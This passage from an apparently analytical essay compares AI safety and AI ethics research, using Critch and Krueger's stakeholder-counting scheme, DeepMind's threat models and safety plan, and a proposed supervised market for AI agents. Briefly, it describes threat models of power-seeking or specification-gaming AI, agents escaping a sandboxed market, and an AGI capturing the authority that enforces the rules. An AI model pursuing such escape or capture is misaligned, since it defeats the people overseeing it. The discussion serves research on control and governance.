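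A vote might seem fairer than a bet. Suppose the hospital's doctors, its finance office and the regional health authority must choose one of three triage rules, and each ranks all three.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Sickest first | Quickest to treat first | Longest wait first |
| Finance office | Quickest to treat first | Longest wait first | Sickest first |
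| Health authority | Longest wait first | Sickest first | Quickest to treat first |

Two of the three prefer "sickest first" to "quickest to treat first", and two prefer "quickest to treat first" to "longest wait first". But two prefer "longest wait first" to "sickest first", so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option held back until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

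The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too; the group's preference between two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way.

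Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so one way to avoid it is to ask people how strongly they prefer each option and add up the answers. But then somebody has to decide whether a doctor's "seven out of ten" means the same as an accountant's, and people may exaggerate to get more influence. The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites research showing that common ways of combining human preferences into a training reward also break basic consistency rules. These methods are still popular. Dönmez and Falenska found that 75 of the 281 papers in their review treated alignment as combining and optimising preferences, and that these papers typically used people's ratings as a stand-in for the values or norms behind them.

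A designer who combines stakeholders' wishes must therefore give up some reasonable condition, and no calculation can determine which. Groups can still make decisions, as committees and parliaments do every day. Critch recommended research on social choice but also pointed his readers to a paper that warns against treating it as a complete answer to the ethics of AI.

### People who delegate nothing

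Everyone in the examples so far has some share in controlling the machine. But a landlord might use an AI system to choose tenants from a thousand applicants, who have no control over it. Critch and Krueger would count this as single/single delegation, because one landlord delegates to one machine and the applicants delegate nothing. A sociotechnical researcher would start with the applicants, because they are harmed if the system is prejudiced, and most will never learn why it rejected them.

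Critch did consider such people. In discussing side-effect research, he distinguishes a system that fails its primary stakeholders from one that causes problems for other people, and he thinks the second problem is more important and harder to prevent. He expected the worst difficulties where two systems cause harm by interacting, because courts are better at punishing harm when they can find a responsible party. He gave the area only 4 out of 10 for helpfulness because existing research mostly dealt with accidents affecting the user. But he files side-effect research under single/single, where outsiders are people a system should avoid harming and are not included in the count.

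Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, place these outsiders at the centre of alignment. They criticise two common accounts, that an AI system should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They consider both incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance when a system deals with many parties in many settings. They also think both rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people its actions affect. On this view, even if a landlord is delighted with his system, the applicants are also owed reasons, including those whose beliefs about a good society differ from his. Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems follow principles produced by fair processes, and they argue that this reveals forms of misalignment that other accounts miss. The landlord's obedient system could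 be one example.

Unequal power can distort the result even when outsiders are included. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses a review of 84 documents on ethical principles for AI. The review found apparent global agreement on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. However, private industry had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. The documents also used the same words for different things. Some people think "fairness" requires only an unbiased process, while others think it also concerns who gains and loses from the technology.

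Someone must also decide whose views to include, even when a system learns values from people's behaviour instead of from written rules. Engineers still have to choose whether the system learns from everybody or leaves out people who are cruel or fanatical. Gabriel argues that no amount of data can settle this, because facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what anyone should do.

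Gabriel's account of rights also counts against Critch's formula in particular. He describes rights as claims that individuals hold against a group and that cannot easily be added up. If a tenant has a right not to lose her home because of her religion, no benefit to the landlord, however large, should outweigh it. A weighted sum does not naturally accommodate such a claim, because a sufficiently large gain for others can outweigh the tenant's loss however much weight she gets. Gabriel thinks it may generally be easier to align a machine that maximises a reward with moral theories that also maximise something. This is one reason he doubts that researchers can solve the technical task first and choose the values later.

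Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked who makes the decisions in the field of AI safety as a whole. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they observed that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. The British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on advanced models. They argued that the technical agenda attracting this money was inadequate for the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the present and future dangers of advanced AI. Adding stakeholders to a technical problem does not answer this criticism if the same researchers and companies still choose the problem.

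Others objected to widening the term "safety" in this way. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained to Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that it confused the survival of civilisation with the diversity of the people in AI-generated pictures. Critch also wanted to keep the terms apart, but because he thought both existential safety and ordinary safety deserved attention under their own names. His essay defines AI safety, existential safety, alignment, ethics and governance separately. Separate names prevent confusion, but someone must still decide which of these areas should get the £100 million.

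### Counting more people

One reply to these objections is to count more parties. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) studies misalignment among any set of parties, which can include individual people, AI agents and composite bodies such as companies. A researcher could count the landlord, the applicants and the machine as parties and ask how far each pair's goals conflict. The economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit similarly distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on everyone else. They think social alignment requires enforcing existing rules on developers and operators as well as writing new rules for AI systems.

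Counting more stakeholders helps by making outsiders visible, but listing a thousand applicants as parties doesn't give any of them a way to challenge the landlord. Korinek and Balwit's proposal goes further because it involves rules, which have consequences for whoever breaks them.

In a comment on Critch's essay, Christiano suggested another way to include more people. If researchers solved single/single alignment, AI systems that each represented one person could take part in markets and democracies on that person's behalf. The applicants could then have their own AI advisers find out why the landlord's system had rejected them and help them complain. Critch replied that making everyone individually more powerful might only speed society towards a destructive outcome. He preferred systems designed from the start to fit into society, so that outsiders can inspect how they work and see that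 they are fair. Christiano's proposal also depends on whether applicants can afford a good adviser and whether the landlord has to answer its questions.

The interviewer and alignment researcher Daniel Filan objected to the emphasis on the number of stakeholders. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law for giving the public, at least in Europe, a bargaining position against technology companies. Filan answered that corporate boards and EU regulators serve different interests of different sections of humanity. He thought the way the governing structure works mattered more than how many people take part in it, since established companies can capture a regulator and use it against their competitors.

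Filan nevertheless expected that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help prevent extinction, because nearly everybody wants to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology less favourably than its staff do. This helps explain why counting stakeholders suits Critch's own problem better than the sociotechnical one. Almost any large group will give the same answer on whether humanity should survive, so it matters less who belongs to it, whereas the answer on who gets the flat may depend entirely on whether the group consists of landlords or tenants.

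### Replacing the formula with a procedure

A second reply is to look for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the right weights. Gabriel argues that people will continue to disagree about morality for good reasons, so building a single moral theory into powerful machines would impose it on others. He considers three procedures. The first is to find principles that people from different traditions already accept, each for their own reasons, with human rights as the leading candidate. The second is to ask what principles people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own position in society. The third is to combine individual views by voting or a similar method, so it is subject to Arrow's theorem.

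Each has drawbacks. Most people accept rights against violence, but these give little guidance on what an AI system should do with its time, and rights to goods such as health care have less support. Choices made behind a veil of ignorance depend on what kind of AI people imagine. Gabriel thinks they would probably want safety and some human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off first.

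*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of the second procedure, with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position more often chose principles that favoured the worst-off, and more often stood by their choice on reflection. The difference came from thinking more about fairness, and was not explained by political views or attitudes to risk. So the veil can shift people's choices in the direction that critics of unequal power would want. A landlord who might turn out to be an applicant has a reason to care how the system treats applicants. But the researchers still decided who took part and what the options were, and the results would matter outside an experiment only if a company accepted them.

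Großmann considers Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values. However, he argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the proposal moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People who disagree about fairness will disagree about which process is fair. A group also can't settle its own membership by a vote, because somebody first has to decide who may vote.

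He adds that AI systems may gradually change the preferences and values by which people later judge them, for example by making people more comfortable with machines that act on their own. No choice of procedure removes this difficulty, since a company could hold a fair consultation among users whose opinions its product had helped to form.

Moving the problem can still be progress. People who will never agree about religion often accept the same court, and a losing side may put up with a decision if it had a hearing and can appeal. Großmann's objection is strongest against the claim that a fair procedure would finish the task, and much weaker against using a procedure that people can keep correcting.

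There is good reason to expect corrections. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. The paper cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour no answer in a substantial portion of the preference data used to train models. Someone has to interpret the principles, and many of these interpretations appear only in a model's responses after release. For example, a fair assembly could agree that a housing system must be "fair to applicants" without settling whether it may consider a gap in someone's employment record.

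For this reason, *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) recommends focusing less on how people take part in training AI and more on making AI answerable to those it affects. It takes unelected officials as its example. Most people accept a public health officer's decisions, even controversial ones, when elected bodies oversee the office and the officer can give reasons that others may challenge. In the landlord's case, a regulator would have power over housing systems, each rejected applicant would get an explanation, and someone could overturn the result. According to Stanford University, participants at a workshop that Lazar co-organised raised a similar idea when they asked how people could keep challenging the rules that guide a model's training, much as citizens contest a constitution through lawsuits or civil disobedience. They also noted that much safety work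 leaves out community advocacy groups.

These proposals return to accountability, one of the two areas Critch rated most helpful. In his essay, he even calls for companies to answer to the public as well as to their users. The agreement is substantial, but it comes from the part of his thinking that depends least on counting stakeholders.

### What the numbers carry over

The counting scheme gives a faithful account of some social problems and a misleading one of others.

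| Case | Kind of delegation | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and a finance office disagree about triage | Multi/single | How much say each should have |
| Two firms drop human checks because they compete | Multi/multi | Who outside the firms pays for it |
| A landlord's system chooses tenants | Single/single | That the applicants bear the mistakes and have no say |
| A government uses an obedient model to find its critics | Single/single | Whether the government is entitled to such a tool |

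In the first two cases, the people in conflict are the ones who delegate. The scheme captures the sociotechnical point that relations among institutions can cause harm. It also gives engineers specific problems to work on, such as designing a machine that two owners who distrust each other could both accept. An engineer who knew only the single/single problem would have had no reason to look for Critch's shifting weights.

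The other two cases look simple if we only count stakeholders, although power is most unequal there. Someone could try to correct this by adding the applicants or the government's critics to the list. That might help the applicants, because a landlord and a tenants' association can reach a compromise that leaves both better off than a lawsuit would.

Counting stakeholders does much less for the critics, whose case comes from the 2021 harm taxonomy. Giving them a share of control would make it a case of multi/single delegation, and a designer could then look for a policy that balanced their wishes against the government's. A system that reported half of the critics might even be Pareto optimal. But the critics need the government not to build the system, or a court to stop it, and no choice of weights inside the system would achieve either.

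## Whether the two research communities came together

The two camps could reconcile in four ways without settling political disagreements such as what a government owes its critics: they could use the same words, describe the same problem, run projects together and agree on what to fund first. They got further with some of these than with others. DeepMind's publications are a good place to start, because the laboratory employed people from both camps and kept publishing on both camps' questions after 2021.

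### A research programme for cooperation

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which Critch found encouraging, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues asked AI researchers to study problems of cooperation, where agents could make themselves jointly better off but can't easily do so. The agents may be people, machines, companies or states. Allan Dafoe was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. His seven co-authors worked at DeepMind, and most of the group came from research on multi-agent systems.

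They divided the skills that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In one of their examples, a car has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A driver in the next lane must understand what the car is trying to do, and the car must be able to signal it. Even then, the driver may make room only if the car commits to moving on instead of staying in the lane. Across a city, an institution such as a congestion charge could reduce the jams caused by drivers' separate choices.

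The two firms that dropped their human checks understood each other well enough but had no way to make a binding commitment. Dafoe and colleagues wanted more research on situations like this, where the parties' interests partly conflict. They expected many researchers to concentrate on easier cases where all the agents have the same goals.

They also warned that cooperative skills have harmful uses. Agents can cooperate to exclude others, and some of the skills are closely related to coercion. For example, an AI system that can bind itself to keep a promise could also bind itself to carry out a threat, as the military systems do in one version of the Flash War.

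The paper was a collaboration between a governance scholar and multi-agent researchers, and its acknowledgements thank both Critch and Rohin Shah. But it did not take up the sociotechnical camp's question of who has power over whom. Dafoe and colleagues consider the problem of cooperation fairly well defined "for any given situation and set of agents", though someone still has to choose which agents to include. Sellers who fix prices, for example, have solved their own cooperation problem, and the result looks bad only if the customers are included too.

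### Critch's story in a list of threats

In 2022, DeepMind's alignment team published *Threat Model Literature Review*, which summarises ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. It sorts them by technical cause and by how that cause leads to catastrophe. The two causes are specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flaw in the objective its designers gave it, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces unintended behaviour in other situations.

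In eight of the ten accounts, a misaligned system that seeks power leads to disaster. The other two are Critch's Production Web and a story by Christiano in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure until human values no longer shape society. The team labelled both "Specification Gaming ➜ Interaction of Multiple Systems".

That label treats interaction as a separate route to catastrophe, as Critch wanted, but it still places the original fault in the objectives of individual systems, as Christiano had. The team's summary did, however, fairly report how much Critch blamed competition.

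The team listed two strengths of his account. It gave specific scenarios, and it seemed plausible because society already has similar problems without advanced AI, such as the conduct of fossil fuel companies. The only weakness the team listed came from commenters, who said such failures would no longer threaten human existence once somebody had solved single/single alignment.

The team called this a weakness because it was judging how well each account helped it think of alignment projects and choose between them. If ordinary alignment research would prevent the Production Web, the story gives an alignment team nothing new to do. A danger that alignment would remove is still a good reason to work on alignment, and the team warned readers not to take its lists as overall verdicts. The review leaves out Critch's reply that competing boards might knowingly settle for less alignment than they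 could have.

By 2022, agent-centric researchers at DeepMind had read Critch's work and picked up his term "single-single", but they had found no reason in it to change their plans.

### Why structural risks fell outside a safety plan

Three years later, the laboratory published a much longer plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, in which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) described how a developer could prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They had in mind systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they thought might plausibly exist by 2030. Dafoe, who had joined Google DeepMind by then, was a co-author.

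They sorted risks into four areas according to what kind of remedy might work.

| Area | What happens | What mainly drives it | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hostile user | Main subject |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | A hostile AI system | Main subject |
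| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | A complicated world | Out of scope |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | Out of scope |

In a footnote that addresses Critch and Krueger, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "alignment" more broadly than they do, and say that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment" would mainly be what they call structural risks. Their list of structural risks includes a gradual loss of human control, for which they cite both Kulveit and colleagues and Critch's 2021 post. They leave the whole list to future work.

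They give several reasons. Structural risks are a much bigger category than the others, and each often needs its own remedy. A developer can retrain its model, but it can't create on its own the norms and institutions that many of these problems require. People may also disagree about what counts as a solution, which makes the question political. Finally, structural causes act over long periods, so in principle society has plenty of time to respond.

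Most of these reasons are good ones for a technical team at one company. Few people would want DeepMind's engineers to decide how a society should respond to the loss of most jobs. Shah and colleagues also call technical work only half the picture, and they want wider agreement on standards to keep competition from starting a race to the bottom on safety. They also expect better alignment methods to help governments, because regulators can demand more of a model if developers know how to train it towards loosely worded goals.

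The argument about time is weaker. Elsewhere in the plan, Shah and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up AI research until people have very little time to notice a problem and react. The economy and the state might then change just as quickly. Kulveit and colleagues add that people could lose their means of correcting society during these changes, which would make the first years matter much more than the later ones.

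The emphasis on slow causes also leaves out fast failures among many systems. In the Flash War, neither country wants the war and aligning any single system would not have prevented it, which fits the plan's short definition of a structural risk. But the war ends too quickly to fit the longer description, in which there is time to respond. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and don't cover everything. The omission is still awkward, because engineers could do more about this kind of failure than about most structural risks.

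The plan by Shah and colleagues does include one of the sociotechnical camp's oldest concerns. Its first example of misalignment is automated decision systems that reject an excessive share of loan applications from minority groups. They suggest this may happen because part of the model changes its assessment according to the applicant's protected status. Critics of such systems would welcome the attention, but many would also ask why the bank uses the system and how a rejected applicant can appeal. The plan treats the harm as a fault to find inside a model, so the camps define the problem differently even when they discuss the same example.

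A government's use of an obedient model to find its critics is harder to classify, because the plan defines both misuse and misalignment by what the developer intends. If the government built the model itself, the developer intends the harm, so neither definition applies.

### Agents in a supervised market

Eight months after the safety plan, another group at Google DeepMind argued for nearly the opposite emphasis. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. They thought general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which had it alone. Sébastien Krier worked on both papers, so a lack of contact between the groups does not explain the difference.

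Tomašev and colleagues call such a network a patchwork AGI, and give the example of agents writing a financial report. One agent divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. Together they can produce a report that might be beyond any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to build many such groups, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheap specialist is often good enough.

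A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI would emerge from a growing network without being released, and perhaps without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that agents from different owners deal with each other in a specially designed market, whose rules would serve some of the purposes that training serves for a single model.

An agent entering this market would first register a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. It would also register a role, such as data analyst, that determined what information and tools it could use. Before taking on a task with serious consequences, it would deposit a bond. The contract would set limits on the task, and a separate AI judge would check the result before releasing the payment. If an independent overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or carelessly, the bond would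 go to the injured party or into an insurance pool.

The two-firm game gives an idea of how large a bond would have to be. Each firm gains one point by dropping its human checks, whatever the other does. If an overseer catches a firm with probability p and takes a bond worth B points, the firm expects to lose pB. It will keep its checks if

pB > 1.

If the overseer catches every offence, any bond above one point is enough. If it catches one in four, the bond must be worth more than four points, which is the most a firm can earn in the game. Weak monitoring could therefore make the market too expensive for honest firms to enter.

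Agents would also pay a Pigouvian tax, a charge for harm they did to others in the market. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee, because it would make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, while an agent that added new and verifiable information would pay little. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if transactions suddenly multiplied or one group began to take over the computing power.

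This comes closer to Critch's remedy for the Production Web than anything else DeepMind had published. Like Critch, Tomašev and colleagues worry about competitive pressure. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but concede that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. They also want countries to harmonise their rules so that dangerous agents can't escape them by moving, which is what the automated companies do in one version of Critch's story.

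The market is one of four layers of protection, along with safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation, which includes liability and insurance. Each agent must still be aligned individually, so Tomašev and colleagues add to agent-centric work rather than replace it.

Tomašev and colleagues are in one respect more agent-centric than Critch, who avoided calling the Production Web an agent. They compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can have aims that differ from those of their members, and they want monitors to search the network for clusters that may be turning into an "intelligence core". They are still looking for a dangerous agent, but at the level of the group. A market with no such core would pass this test, yet it could still do what the Production Web does through ordinary competition between companies.

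They acknowledge practical difficulties. The market should be separate from the open internet and the financial system, but it is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, and each connection that lets them do so is a possible escape route. Human checkers at these connections might receive more requests than they could read. A powerful company or the patchwork AGI could capture the central authority that keeps the register and enforces the rules. Many of the measures do not yet exist in a usable form.

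The same kind of failure is peripheral to the safety programme in one of the two DeepMind papers and central to the programme in the other. This difference is healthy in a research laboratory, but it means nobody can cite DeepMind as having settled the question of priorities.

### Who writes with whom

One laboratory may not be typical, but Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for collaboration across the whole field. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its terms came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classified each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

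| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

In a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside one field. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, the figure would be about half. The gap was too large to be explained by how the authors were labelled.

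It is hard to see at first how most collaborations can stay inside one field when half of the authors are mixed. The other figures suggest an answer. Safety authors had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 per cent with each other. For every collaboration between the fields, there were therefore 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The share inside one field is then

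(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831,

which is exactly the headline figure. The calculation seems to allow for only two groups, so the mixed authors must either have dropped out of it or gone into one group or the other. If they dropped out, the 83.1 per cent describes collaboration among people who had already specialised, and says little about the half who had not.

The "mixed" label is also weak evidence that an author works in both fields. An author with ten papers on deceptive AI systems and a single mention of fairness would qualify, and authors who write more papers are more likely to use a term from each list. The truth probably lies between the two impressions these numbers give. Many researchers have touched on both subjects, but far fewer have written with specialists from the other field.

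According to Roytburg and Miller, 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 90.7 per cent. Joint research that depends on so few people could shrink quickly if some of them changed jobs.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they had not been peer-reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. This is reasonable for a study of conferences, but much of the argument between Critch and Christiano took place on internet forums, and ARCHES circulated as a preprint. A study of conferences also misses work by sociologists and lawyers, who often publish in journals and books. The study also lacks the 2025 papers from two of the largest machine-learning conferences, because their proceedings were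 not yet in the databases it used.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers said rather than who wrote them. They classed only 59 of their 3,555 papers, or 1.7 per cent, as bridging the two fields. On collective safety, the topic nearest to Critch and Krueger's concerns, they found only six that did so. By comparison, nearly a tenth of Roytburg and Miller's papers used terms from both lists. The difference fits the earlier suspicion that words spread more easily than shared work, but the two studies chose their papers differently, so the comparison is loose.

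Their collection ends in July 2025, before *Distributional AGI Safety* and everything published in 2026. It can show how separate the fields were five years after ARCHES, but not whether that has changed since.

The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" also match the two camps only roughly. An engineer who removes racial bias from a model by adjusting its training data would probably count as an ethics researcher, though she is trying to fix a single system. Critch would count as a safety researcher, though he often blames institutions. If he persuaded every safety researcher to study competition between companies, neither study would necessarily show any change, because their papers would still count as AI safety.

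### Critch's forecast of neglect

In 2021, Critch predicted that researchers concerned with extinction risk would keep neglecting multi/multi delegation for at least three to five years. He expected multi-agent research to flourish elsewhere, so his forecast of neglect applied only to that community, which he knew well.

Critch's prediction of neglect seems to have been right for the first three years. DeepMind's alignment team devoted two of its ten threat models to interacting systems and found little to act on in Critch's. DeepMind's main safety plan still set aside most multi/multi failures in April 2025. By then, *Gradual Disempowerment* and the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, both from early 2025, were important exceptions. Critch gave no measure of neglect, so how long it lasted depends on whether a few substantial reports are enough to end it.

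The change is easier to see in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million for outside researchers. The other backers were the Cooperative AI Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google's charitable arm, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Google DeepMind said that most safety evaluations test models in isolation and that nobody yet had the tools to predict how large groups of agents would behave. The money is for realistic test environments, the study of agent networks, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control whole populations of agents.

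The wording of the Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, draws partly on the counting scheme in Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, which the call lists among the earlier work it builds on. According to the call, most groups of agents now work for a single principal, but "multi-principal, multi-agent" interactions are beginning to appear. The report's terms for these two cases are single/multi and multi/multi delegation.

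The funders also expect, as Critch had argued against Christiano, that commercial pressure will solve some multi-agent problems and leave others unsolved. They ask each applicant to explain why companies are unlikely to solve the applicant's chosen problem.

The fund is modest, enough for ten projects if each received $1 million, which single grants can reach. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had over £27 million available for some 60 projects on making AI systems "act as we intend them to". That is more than three times as much money. Some of those projects may involve several agents, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does not suggest that funders had come to rank Critch's problem first.

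This call may not contradict the previous year's safety plan. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of the plan partly because a single developer could do little about them, and in 2026 Google DeepMind gave much the same reason for paying outsiders: "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone."

Governments and companies were also starting to treat groups of agents as a separate subject. In May 2026, researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles. The sixth, "multi-agent stability", covers failures that arise when agents interact, such as an error that spreads from one agent to the next or a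 feedback loop that no agent started on purpose.

Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information. Anthropic, for example, limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can pass a task down a chain. Companies that use the agents should test them together, even if each agent has passed its own safety tests. The experiments on AI teams also support such joint testing. Casper and Mindermann describe the principle as one of the newest in the field, with less settled practice than some of the others.

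Multi-agent stability covers only part of what Critch feared. Engineers can look for a fault such as a feedback loop between two programs. But competition may lead every company to drop its human checks without any fault of this kind, and the principle does little to prevent that. The main report's executive summary comes closer to addressing this problem. It attributes many recent incidents to developers who did not use existing safety methods, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability.

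The main report also moved in the sociotechnical camp's direction. The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power networks and other institutions for failures that developers don't prevent. It cites a growing number of incidents, which had shown that prevention was not enough. Researchers who had never accepted the sociotechnical argument could support this addition on that evidence alone.

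The contributors were an unusually mixed group. They included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, both known for their concern about extinction, and Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's research on the ethics of its algorithms. Officials from China, India, Japan and South Korea also took part. But a shared list of priorities commits nobody to much, and a document with so many contributors tends to include each group's favourite subject without establishing which should take priority when money is short.

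Conferences give similar evidence. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both fields in its name, and Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to its members because they saw those members as working where the two fields meet. A joint conference lets researchers hear each other's papers, but it will take several years of publications to see whether they go on to write any together.

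The forecast of neglect held for at least three years, probably four, and began to fail at about the time Critch had said it might. The work that followed was mostly technical research on how agents interact. It addressed part of Critch's 2021 complaint but did much less for the social scientists he thought engineers were neglecting.

### The case for separate agendas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh doubted that the camps should come together. There is also a practical argument for keeping the agendas apart, because researchers who have to solve everything at once can't tell whether they have solved anything. Dafoe and colleagues wanted "Cooperative AI" to have a precise technical meaning because they feared it would otherwise become a vague term that also covered aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI. Christiano had defended his narrow definition of alignment in much the same way, and Shah and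 colleagues separate their four areas because different remedies suit them.

Roytburg and Miller argue for integrating the two fields. They hold that a truly safe system must also be just, and that a just system must be robust enough for people to control. They suggest starting where the fields already have similar problems. Ethics researchers want automated decisions to be transparent so the people affected can understand them, and safety researchers want to interpret a model's internals so they can audit it. Both are trying to make opaque systems easier to understand, and some of the same methods might help.

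They also describe two arguments that keep the fields apart. Critics of AI safety say that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money from people whom AI is already harming, who often have little power. Engineers answer that demands for justice or inclusion can be too general to guide anyone who has to train a model. A common vocabulary doesn't settle either dispute, because the first is about priorities and the second is about method. Someone who thinks extinction is a remote fantasy and someone who thinks it is likely within 20 years will probably disagree about who should get a grant, however well they understand each other.

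Separate agendas are easiest to defend when each group can finish its work without the other. For example, a researcher can study whether a model has hidden goals without a theory of housing law. A lawyer helping tenants rejected by a model can demand an explanation from the landlord without knowing how a much more capable version might behave. Independent groups can also criticise each other more freely, which matters when companies pay for much of the research.

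The division of labor works less well for problems that each group expects someone else to handle. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks to new institutions and future research. The joint funding call excludes research aimed at advocating particular laws. The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific agreement, not a policy document. Each limit is sensible, but together they leave few people responsible for studying how much competitive pressure an industry can withstand before its companies stop supervising their AI systems.

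Agent markets are a case where separate groups would have to share knowledge. To tax an agent for the damage it does, a market's designers need to estimate that damage. They can measure how much slower a cluttered database has become, but they can't measure in the same way what a family loses when a landlord's AI agent wrongly rejects them as tenants. Researchers who have studied such families could help with the estimate even if they don't share the designers' belief that AI might cause human extinction.
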